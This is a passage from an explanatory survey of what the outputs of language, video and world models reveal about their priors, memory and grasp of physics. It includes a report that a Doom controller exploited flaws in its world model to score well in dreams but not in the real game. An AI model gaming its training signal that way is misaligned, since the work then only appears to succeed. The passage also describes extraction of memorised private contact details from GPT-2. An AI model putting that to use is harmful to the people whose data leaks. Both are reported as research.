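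They also applied the method to future events. For superhuman AI, the program gave GPT-4 a year by which AI reaches human level and prompted it for the year when AI might surpass people in all areas. The program then drew the next human-level year uniformly at random between 2024 and that answer. The median answer was 2042. This is weaker evidence than the lifespans, because there is no particular reason to think GPT-4 assigns equal probability to every year in that range for human-level AI. A different rule for drawing the year could have given a different median.

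The results for coins are also doubtful. The program showed GPT-4 the outcome of ten flips, asked it to predict the number of heads in 100, and used the predicted share to simulate ten new flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 expected coins to be almost completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no such belief could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model only repeats the share it has just seen, so that 3 heads in 10 becomes 30 in 100. The share then drifts by chance until the ten flips happen to be all heads or all tails, after which it can't change. On average, the share stays the same from one step to the next, so about 30% of chains that start with 3 heads in 10 end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

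Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting value, which should make no difference if a chain has reached a real prior. GPT-4o-mini's results changed with the start, as the calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around a fair coin wherever they began. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only result where the chain could get stuck. A chain can therefore pass this test and still be misleading. In the lifespan task, every model they tried reached similar results from different starts. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so its coin results could have either explanation.

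### Topic and ability

In Kwon and Zou's study, fewer than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts (fewer than 65 of about 32,000) were about law. They warn that this doesn't mean GPT-OSS is worse at law than the other families, because the probability that a model starts writing about law is different from the probability that it answers a legal question well once asked. They cite a 2023 legal benchmark, which is older than GPT-OSS, and report no scores of their own. Their reasoning holds without such scores, but the study doesn't show how good GPT-OSS is at law.

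The fact that a model often writes about a topic doesn't prove that it is good at it either. The study's graders judged how advanced the programming and mathematics texts were, but did not check whether the solutions were correct.

The topics also depend on the seed, even when it names no subject. Kwon and Zou split the seeds of each style into two halves and got nearly the same mix of topics from both, but the mix differed between styles. Openings such as "This study analyzes" led more often to medicine and biology, probably because many research summaries in those fields begin that way. Programming and mathematics were among the most common topics after "Well," or a lone punctuation mark.

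An empty chat template has a stronger effect. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 models trained as assistants only the marker that opens the user's turn. The models wrote messages a user might send, and more than half of the larger model's messages were requests for information. Closely related Llama models had written stories and philosophy when given Kwon and Zou's seeds without the template.

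## What do dreams show about memory?

Dreams sometimes copy text from the training data word for word, such as the working social media addresses in Llama's loops. The weights must hold such text in some form. A dream also depends on a second kind of memory, a record of its own earlier output, which the context or an internal state holds only until the dream ends.

When a video model generates a street from one of its training videos, the street comes from its weights. If the model invents a red door and shows the same door after the camera turns away and back, it is using frames it generated earlier in the dream.

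### Training text, word for word

A model's score is a poor indicator of whether it has memorised anything. GPT-2's error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, and many researchers assumed that such a small gap meant almost no memorisation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They gave GPT-2 only a start token and generated 200,000 dreams of 256 tokens each, drawing every token from the 40 most likely.

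Some of these dreams reproduced the whole MIT licence, a standard software notice, and several hundred contained the user guidelines of a streaming site. Both texts probably occurred many times in the training data. To find rarer passages, the researchers made two more sets of 200,000 texts, one with extra randomness at the start and one that opened with a few words from web pages. They ranked all 600,000 texts by several signs of memorisation and examined 1,800 of the highest-ranked. These contained 604 different passages from the training data, 191 of them in the dreams that began from nothing. Because the researchers selected the 1,800 for signs of memorisation, the result doesn't mean that GPT-2 copies a third of what it writes.

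Of the 604 passages, 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some passages occurred in only one training document. Carlini and colleagues call a string k-eidetic memorised if the model can reproduce it and it appears in at most k training documents. A licence that appears on thousands of web pages has a very large k, and we would expect a model to learn it. A phone number with k = 1 was memorised exactly from a single page, although GPT-2 processed that page about 12 times during training.

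Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, examined what happens just before a model produces memorised text. They gave the largest Llama 2 model 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a word or symbol. It kept repeating in 22% of cases. In the rest it eventually wrote something else, usually meaningless text but occasionally a passage from its training data.

Ko and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each token as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if one token is certain and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. Before memorised text appeared, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for a number of tokens. In one example, the model wrote "The Lord is my shepherd", the opening of a psalm, after such a stretch. Entropy sometimes rose before meaningless text too, but usually less and for fewer tokens.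 The researchers therefore describe the long rise as necessary but not sufficient for memorised text.

A direct test of the link between uncertainty and copying used short inputs chosen to keep the model uncertain. After these inputs, 22.2% of the model's outputs contained memorised text, compared with 10.8% after random tokens. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause the copying and doesn't merely precede it. A plausible explanation is that an uncertain model produces many different openings, and once the first words of a memorised passage are in the context, the rest becomes very likely.

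### Copying or coincidence?

A long exact match is better evidence of copying than a short one, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how predictable the text is. If each token of a passage had a one-in-ten chance of following the last, a model would produce 50 matching tokens by chance once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. In a legal formula where each token is 91% certain, it would do so about once in 100 attempts. Ko and colleagues required a match of at least 50 tokens and discarded any in which fewer than a tenth of the tokens were distinct, which removes most loops.

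Loops were a problem for Carlini and colleagues too, because GPT-2 gave high probability to texts such as "I love you" written over and over. They therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity on each text with the text's size after compression by zlib, a common program for shrinking files. A loop has low perplexity and shrinks to almost nothing, while a memorised string of random characters has low perplexity but hardly shrinks. Among dreams generated without a prompt, 59 of 100 candidates chosen by this comparison contained memorised text, against 9 of 100 chosen by perplexity alone. The researchers searched the web for every candidate, and OpenAI then checked them against GPT-2's training data.

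Most companies don't allow that last check. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 10 terabytes of web text as a substitute for the training data. They gave chat models ordinary requests, such as a tutorial on changing a tyre, so each reply was a dream seeded by a user's message. They measured the share of the output made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word in the web text. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Encyclopedia articles written by the models had the most overlap, at more than 27%, and creative writing had much less.

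Fifty characters is only eight or nine English words, so some of these matches are stock phrases that anyone might write. To estimate how many, Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people who had written about the same films, questions and story ideas. The people's texts generally overlapped less with the web, though a few human plagiarists copied more than any model. The researchers also had the models write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models can't have memorised reports of the later events, so the overlap there comes from stock phrases or older articles. Much of the extra overlap for the earlier events is probably memorised text.

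Very long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The web collection ended in March 2022 and left out private sources, so the true figures could be higher.

### Recordings inside a world model

Some agents learn to play a game by training a world model on recorded play and then practising in the model's dreams. If the model has memorised particular recordings, its dreams may reproduce them. In *Imagined Memorisation* (2026), Ng tested two such agents, DreamerV3 and IRIS, on four Atari games. The aim was to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given recording was in its training data, which is called membership inference.

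In the most successful test, the world model received the start of a recorded game and the actions that followed, then dreamed the corresponding frames. The closer the dream was to the recording, the more likely the recording was to be a training example. Ng measured the test's performance by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training recording scores better than a randomly chosen recording from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. For IRIS playing Ms. Pac-Man, the AUC was 0.999 after 45 imagined frames, or after 30 according to another version of Ng's abstract. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside recordings, the test correctly identified 98% of the training recordings. The result for DreamerV3 on the game Krull was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.682.

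The usual test for language models, which relies on unusually low prediction error, identified none of the training recordings in the same Ms. Pac-Man model. It did worse than chance in five of eight trials across the games. Ng's explanation is that different players produced the training recordings and the outside recordings, so the two groups covered different situations. If the outside recordings showed easier situations, the model would predict them well without having been trained on them.

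The same mismatch makes the 0.999 harder to interpret. Ng argues that the mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison of frames, but a world model may also generate familiar parts of a game more accurately without having memorised any one recording. Testing the model on new recordings by the same player would distinguish memorisation from familiarity with those parts of the game.

### A skill that survived in the world model

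An agent such as DreamerV3 contains both a world model and an actor, a separate network that chooses the actions. When the agent forgets how to play a game, the loss could be in either part. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained a DreamerV3 agent on four small grid puzzles, one after another. The agent kept all its old recordings, and the world model continued to train on them. Even so, at the end of each of the three runs, the agent could no longer pass the second puzzle. Its average scores were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, and a pass required 0.6.

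To test what the world model had retained, Nijjer took its average predicted reward at moments of success in old recordings and subtracted its average at moments without a reward. The retention ratio is this difference at the end of training divided by the difference just after the agent learned the puzzle. A ratio of 1 means the world model distinguishes success as well as it did then, and 0 means it no longer can. For the lost puzzle, the ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01.

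Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor entirely in dreams. Each dream began from a position in an old recording and lasted 15 steps. Nijjer graded the dreams using the world model's own predictions and trained the actor to copy the actions in the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs, with scores between 0.85 and 0.92. The agent's normal method, trial and error in dreams from the same frozen model, failed in all three. The world model therefore still held enough information for the actor to relearn the skill, even though the agent's play suggested that the skill was gone.

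Nijjer also had new agents rehearse this way throughout training, and these agents passed all four puzzles in every run. On the second puzzle, they did better than agents that copied successful real recordings, averaging 0.815 while the copying agents averaged 0.684.

Grading the dreams turned out to be difficult. In a puzzle with lava, 99.7% of the dreams reached an ending, such as success or death, before the 15 steps were up, but the model kept generating and the grader kept counting. Between 10% and 38% of the dreams that the actor copied were ones in which it had walked into the lava. The corrected grade starts from

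realised reward = Σ γᵗ · pₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, pₜ is the probability that the dream is still going at that step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Anything after a likely ending counts for almost nothing. Dreams that reach a reward also rank above those that only seem promising.

The evidence comes from three runs of a small agent in simple puzzles. The world model's memory depended on continued training with the old recordings, because new training without them overwrote what it had learned. A frozen copy of the old actor did no better than the trained one, because the world model had changed how it encoded the same scenes.

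### Leaving and coming back

A model's memory of what it generated earlier in a dream is easiest to test in video. In a revisit test, the camera looks at a place, moves away and returns, and a program compares the two views. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) uses a simple version in which the camera follows a path taken from real footage, retraces it exactly, and then continues for another 32 steps, so that a model can't do well by simply stopping at the old view. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) points out that standard measures of video quality can show that generated scenes look realistic in general, but not that a model has returned to the scene it drew earlier.

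Many video models fail to reproduce things that have left the view because they can use only a fixed number of recent frames, called the context window. Suppose the window holds 20 frames and the camera turns away from a red door for 30. When the camera turns back, no frame in the window shows the door. The weights contain information about doors in general, so the model draws a plausible one, which may be blue. The model can make this mistake even if it has learned that doors keep their colour, because this door's colour is no longer in its input.

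*WORLDMEM* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) added a memory bank to a model trained on the game Minecraft. The bank stores earlier frames with their times and the camera's position and direction. Before the model generates each new frame, a program retrieves stored frames that show the same part of the world. The researchers measured how closely the generated frames matched the real game by PSNR, which is 10 · log₁₀(M² / E), where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared difference between pixels. For scenes beyond the context window, memory raised PSNR from 17.3 to 24.0, so E fell by more than three quarters. With randomly chosen frames from the bank, PSNR reached only 18.3, so most of the improvement came from retrieving relevant frames.

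The benefit of memory has varied in tests on other models. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) reports a large effect on the longest trips to another place and back. The similarity between the views, as measured by an image-recognition network, rose from 0.25 with a sliding window to 0.70 with added memory. In *ReWorld*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they varied the frames available to a single model. They used SSIM, which measures similarity in image structure and equals 1 for identical pictures.

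| Frames available to the model | 16 s trip | 32 s trip | 48 s trip | 64 s trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recent | 0.413 | 0.369 | 0.351 | 0.348 |
| Recent, plus views from nearby positions | 0.436 | 0.393 | 0.394 | 0.375 |
| All | 0.446 | 0.423 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |

Both limited versions also kept the start of the video, which may be one reason the gap between them is small. Keeping every frame worked best, but the computer ran out of memory on the longer trips.

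These results also affect what we can conclude about the model from a successful return. In such systems, a program outside the network often uses the known camera position to decide which old frames to retrieve. The network still has to redraw the scene from those frames, but it doesn't compute the camera's position itself.

### A camera that barely moves

Similarity between the first and last views can be misleading, because a camera that stays still gets an excellent score. In Chen and colleagues' comparison with six other systems, HY-WorldPlay had the most similar first and last views after trips of about 16 seconds, but its picture shifted by only 210 pixels in total on the way out, compared with 332 to 834 for the rest.

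Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing each return with other pairs of frames from the same video:

memory score = (return − ordinary) / (neighbouring − ordinary)

"Return" is the similarity between the first view of a place and the view on returning to it. "Ordinary" is the similarity between two frames equally far apart in time that don't form a return, and "neighbouring" is the similarity between frames close together in time. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the two views of the place are no more alike than an ordinary pair, and 1 means they are as alike as neighbouring frames. If the camera hardly moves, ordinary pairs look alike too, so returning to a place adds no similarity.

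Gu and colleagues averaged this score over several measures, including object identity and scene layout, on 300 combinations of scene and camera path.

| System | Source of earlier information | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | retrieved views | 0.706 |
| HY-WorldPlay | retrieved views | 0.485 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | retrieved views | 0.403 |
| Lyra-2 | views retrieved by 3D geometry | 0.310 |
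| LingBot-World-2-Fast | frames in the context | 0.141 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | frames in the context | 0.100 |
| SANA-WM | compressed internal state | 0.016 |

The four systems with retrieval took the top four places, but they also differ from the others in size and training, so we can't tell from the table alone whether retrieval was the cause. The experiments of Xiao and Chen are better evidence because they changed the memory within one model. WonderWorld, which builds an explicit 3D scene and renders it from each new viewpoint, scored 1.51.

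The order of the systems is less certain, because Gu and colleagues belong to the Alibaba team that built the winner. *WorldCrafter* (2026) also ranked its own system first, with a PSNR of 18.0 between first and return views across 725 videos. Lyra 2.0 reached 14.1, a DreamX model 12.9 and LingBot-World 2 10.4.

Even systems with good memory do worse when the camera takes a harder path. DreamX-World-Memo did much worse when the camera travelled round a long loop than when it went back the way it came. *WorldProbe* (2026) found the same weakness with larger movements and changes of viewpoint, and most of the models it tested scored around or below 5 out of 10 for long-range consistency. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sent the camera away several times and compared the view at each return with the original. Across nine models, the match got worse after the first return.

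Zhou and colleagues also tested events that should continue while the camera is elsewhere. A burning candle, for instance, should be shorter when it comes back into view, so a perfect copy of the earlier frame would be wrong. HY-WorldPlay was the best of the nine models at preserving people, objects and places, but it started only 31.7% of the events the test called for. A model that tends to keep everything still will do well when nothing is supposed to change. In a dream from Xiao and colleagues' Minecraft model, which stores the time of each frame, wheat planted earlier had grown by the time the camera returned.

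## Do the dreams of video and game models obey physics?

The laws of motion determine where a rolling ball should be at every moment, so researchers can measure how far a generated video departs from them. They can't measure errors as precisely for the wheat in a Minecraft dream, because nobody can say exactly how tall it should be when the camera returns.

### Bouncing balls

An early test used balls bouncing in a box. *Modeling Temporal Dependencies in High-Dimensional Sequences* (2012) traces it to 2007 work by Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. A program simulates the balls and draws each moment as a tiny picture, and a network learns to predict the next picture. Sutskever and Hinton used a chain of small networks, one per frame, in which the internal state for one frame influences the next. They trained it on 10,000 videos of 100 frames each, according to *Comprehensive Exploration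 of Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), and their later, recurrent version generated better videos.

*Learning distant cause and effect using only local and immediate credit assignment* (2019) explains that researchers judge such models by their next-frame error and by watching their dreams. A tiny error in a ball's angle soon puts the ball in the wrong place, but a viewer can still see whether the balls keep their size and rebound from the walls. The 2012 paper's model more than halved the squared next-frame error, from 2.11 to 0.96, but that error doesn't measure whether the balls bounced properly in its dreams.

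### An agent that practised in a dream of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for the video game Doom entirely in a world model's dreams, without any practice in the real game. Their system has three parts:

- V, for vision, compresses each frame into a code of 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, is a recurrent network with about 1.7 million weights. From the current code, the player's action and its own internal state, it computes probabilities for the next code and for the player's death.
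- C, the controller, has only 1,088 weights. It chooses each action from a weighted sum of the code and M's internal state.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained V and M on them. To generate a dream, a program repeatedly drew the next code from M's probabilities and fed it back to M together with C's next action. They trained C with an evolutionary method that tries many versions of its weights and favours those that keep the agent alive longest in the dream.

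In this scenario, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. M had learned a good deal about the game from random play. In its dreams, walls stopped the player and several fireballs could fly in different directions at once, but M could not keep the number of monsters constant.

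In early experiments, C also learned to exploit flaws in the dream. It moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. C could read M's entire internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the episode as a case of an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

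Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the dream less predictable. M's probabilities form several clusters, which can represent different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. Raising the temperature makes the choice among them more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature of the dream | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
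|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. At a temperature of 0.10, the dreamed monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller got a nearly perfect score in these dreams but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Someone who watched only these dreams would conclude that M had never learned about fireballs, but fireballs appeared as soon as the temperature rose.

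Agents scored highest in the real game after training in a dream at temperature 1.15, which made the dream harder than the game. At 1.30 the average score fell, but the scores varied much less. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing in the real game, because the agents that scored highest in the dream scored lowest in the game.

### Moving balls under controlled conditions

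To find out whether a model has learned a law of motion, researchers need to test it on cases its training didn't cover. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made the training videos with a simulator, so they knew exactly what the videos contained. Each showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without loss of energy, or a ball falling in an arc. They trained models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million of these clips. In the tests, a model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip.

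These models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. They work on all the frames together rather than feeding each frame back to produce the next, so the clips are not strictly dreams. This also makes the results useful here, because errors that build up from frame to frame can't explain the failures.

A program located each ball in the generated frames, calculated its speed, and averaged the difference from the correct speed. Even on the simulator's own videos, this method gave an error of 0.010 for constant motion. The largest model in the main comparison, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error there fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when its training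 set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 clips, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls, with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25, and fast balls, with speeds of 3.75 to 4.0. When the first three frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of those two ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most of the speeds inside it right. Similarly, in collisions, the model handled new pairs of starting speeds well if the training pairs surrounded them, and badly if they lay outside.

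In another experiment, all the training balls moved fast from left to right. Given a slow ball, the model sped it up. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, so that some balls moved left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. They conclude that the model was imitating the training cases closest to the new one, even when those cases were misleading.

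Kang and colleagues also tested which features determine the training case a model treats as closest. They trained one model on red balls and blue squares. When a test clip opened with a red square, the model turned it into a ball immediately after the opening frames, and it turned blue balls into squares. This happened in all 1,400 tests. They trained another model on small red balls and large blue ones. Given the opposite pairing, it kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. After comparing every pair of features, they found that the models preserved colour most strongly, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

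The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. The scenes for this test showed a red ball and four kinds of object falling and colliding. The four kinds came from a set of eight, such as bars, jars and other balls, so there were 70 possible combinations. The largest model trained on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations, and people then judged whether its videos looked physically wrong.

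| Combinations in training | Training videos | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table can't separate their effects. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations. Model size mattered too, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

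### Generated video against filmed experiments

For scenes with real objects, a film of what happened can replace a simulator. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built a test called Physics-IQ from 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. The first three seconds serve as the seed, though many systems accept only the last frame of the seed. A system generates the next five seconds, and a program compares them with the film.

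The simplest measure divides the number of pixels where something moves in both videos by the number where something moves in either. If movement covers 100 pixels in each video and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Two other measures account for when the movement happens and how much of it there is, and a fourth compares the colours of the pixels. Two films of the same experiment never match perfectly, and their average overlap by the simplest measure is 68%, so the combined score sets the match between two real films at 100.

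The best system was Google's VideoPoet, which generates video as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text. It scored 29.5 when given the full three seconds of film and 20.3 when given a single frame. Runway Gen 3 had the best score from a single frame, 22.8. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0.

Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can process video, a filmed and a generated version of the same experiment and asked which was generated. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, not much better than guessing, and 86.9% of the time for Google's Lumiere, which came second in the physics test. One video from Runway's system looked realistic but showed something impossible. It was supposed to show a burning match going into a glass of water, but when the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it.

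Realism and physics score were not significantly correlated across the eight versions of the systems tested. With only eight versions, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to count as significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points because it often cut to a new camera position despite instructions to keep the camera still, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure to model physics.

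The text given with the seed can also distort the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall only because the prompt describes it falling. Physics-IQ's descriptions avoid giving away the outcome, but some left out facts that the model needed. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear wording in about a third of the descriptions. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no indication of its speed, so the ball in a generated video could reasonably stop before reaching the duck.

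Rädsch and colleagues, advised by two of the original researchers, rewrote the prompts, removed accidental movements from the reference films and changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally. They then tested six newer systems, starting each video from a single frame. The middle column of the table uses the original prompts, films and scoring, so its scores can be compared with those from 2025.

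| System | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

On the original test, the best score from a single frame rose from 22.8 to 35.4 between the two studies. Sora 2 may have done better than that when it was new. A single run from October 2025 scored 42.8, while the runs in the table, from April 2026, averaged 12.7 with the same prompts. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but didn't find its cause. A commercial system's score may therefore apply only to the version available when it was tested.

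Comparing a generated video with one film also penalises it for showing a different but possible outcome. Measuring physical quantities avoids this problem. *GAUGE* (2026) does so for 22 families of experiments with rigid objects, cables, cloth and soft bodies, using repeated recordings of real experiments. It found that current video models can produce movement that looks right, or closely fits a physical equation, even when the acceleration, the momentum passed on in a collision or the period of a swing is wrong. For example, a ball dropped from one metre might accelerate steadily, but at 6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. It would land after 0.58 seconds instead of 0.45, which few viewers would notice. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt.

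### Does a better-looking dream help an agent?

Some newer models generate video in real time while a user controls what happens. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists GameNGen and Oasis, which imitate 3D games, and Genie 3, which also lets users request events in its world. Researchers could never film the correct continuation for every action a user might take, but they can test whether the model's predictions help an agent choose what to do.

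Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, ran such a test in simulated rooms and with a simulated robot arm. At each step, the agent proposes several plans, and a world model generates what the agent would see under each one. A program scores these predictions and picks a plan. The agent carries it out, observes the actual result and plans again, so no prediction has to stay accurate for long.

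The world models helped. In one task, an agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. An agent guided by a model that processes images and text succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 64.8% of the time with predictions from Runway Gen4. The predictions also reduced the average number of steps from 6.2 to 4.1.

But Zhang and colleagues found that the models with the best-looking video weren't always the most useful. How well the video followed the proposed actions mattered more. If an agent is deciding whether to turn right, a realistic video of the left-hand corridor doesn't help. Extra training on pairs of actions and views improved success more than switching to a stronger video generator did. The researchers gave this training to Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion weights, and Wan 2.1, with 14 billion, then combined each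 with a simple rule-based agent that had to find the place shown in a photograph. The agent succeeded in 30 of 144 trials with the smaller model and 33 with the larger, compared with 3 without a world model.

Most of these tasks involve moving a camera around a room, so they test what the models have learned about space more than what they have learned about forces and collisions.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

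Even a model whose dreams are physically accurate may not have learned the law behind them. The history of astronomy has a well-known example. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes by a force. Newton's law gives its strength as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

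Keyon Vafa, who led the study of Manhattan routes, worked with another team to test whether a transformer would learn Newton's laws. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It could also generate long orbits accurately, so examining its dreams would have revealed very little wrong.

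The researchers therefore tested the model differently, by giving it a little extra training on a new task and looking at how it generalised. A model that already represented orbits in terms of masses, distances and velocities should need few examples to learn the force on a planet. But after training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that described the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which is physically meaningless. For a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

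A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions may not have contained enough information to calculate the force. This could explain part of the failure, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance. Even without the planet's mass, the model should still have predicted a weaker force at a greater distance.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn only what they need to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicted legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the real one.

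### Rules or remembered cases?

*World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical laws, such as objects falling, but do not enforce those laws. This could be because a model learns physical rules but applies them imprecisely, or because it finds the training cases most like the current one and continues in the same way. Both methods would give good results in familiar situations, so the accurate speeds within Kang and colleagues' training range don't favour either explanation.

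The strange speeds outside that range favour the second explanation. A model that had learned an imprecise version of the rule that a moving ball keeps its speed would make errors, but there is no obvious reason why those errors would be biased towards the speeds in the training videos. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar in Lumiere, a large system. When they gave it a video of billiards on a red table, it immediately turned the table green, the usual colour.

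The red square that becomes a ball is weaker evidence, because "red things are balls" was just as reliable in that model's training videos as "things keep their shape". A model that learns rules could have learned the wrong one.

The new combinations of objects count against the idea that models copy whole scenes. No training video contained those four kinds of object together, yet people found nothing physically wrong with 90% of the best model's videos. In another experiment by Kang and colleagues, each training video showed a square and a ball, with only one of them moving. The trained model could still generate a video in which both moved correctly. If it was matching remembered cases, they must have been smaller than a scene, perhaps a single bounce. At that scale, a large stock of remembered cases is hard to distinguish from a rule that works only locally.

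The low Physics-IQ scores fit both explanations, because outsiders don't know which experiments resemble a commercial system's training videos. The wrong accelerations in *GAUGE* also fit both, because a model might have learned the right equation with the wrong constant, or blended many clips of falling objects filmed at different distances.

Kang and colleagues' results may not carry over to commercial systems either. Their models had at most 456 million weights and were trained only on simple shapes. For a system trained on much of the world's video, fewer situations would fall outside the training range, so matching new situations to training cases would fail less often and be harder to detect.

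A model may also contain physical information that doesn't show in its videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video models in reverse on real and impossible videos, going from the finished clip to the noise it could have come from, and recorded the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether a video was physically possible. With one of the models, Wan, the probe was right 81% of the time on videos it had not seen. The probe did no better than chance when given only the compressed video that goes into the model, so the useful information must have arisen inside the model. The same models still generate videos that break the physical laws being tested.

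This supports the idea that the models learn something general about physics, but it doesn't show that they use it when they generate video. As Vafa and colleagues note, a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's output. The probe might also respond to something else in the test videos that accompanies the impossible events. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) sets up a more demanding test by probing for specific quantities, such as the strength of gravity and a ball's launch angle. For its rolling objects, it also varies the background, shape and camera angle, which makes it possible to check whether a probe still works when the same motion looks different.

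## Do dreams of chaotic systems and the weather keep the right long-run behaviour?

A model can predict a planet's orbit far ahead because a small error in its position grows slowly. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow so fast that even the exact equations give a wrong forecast after a while, unless the starting measurements are perfect. A model therefore can't be expected to get the weather right on a particular day late in a dream, but the dream should still have storms about as often as the real atmosphere does, and its weather should keep changing rather than settle into a constant state.

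Chaotic systems are the clearest test of long dreams. Researchers have the true equations for some of them, so they can generate as much correct data as they like. For the weather, they have decades of records. They also know roughly when to stop comparing individual values and start comparing long-run statistics.

### Measuring chaos

The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

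dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

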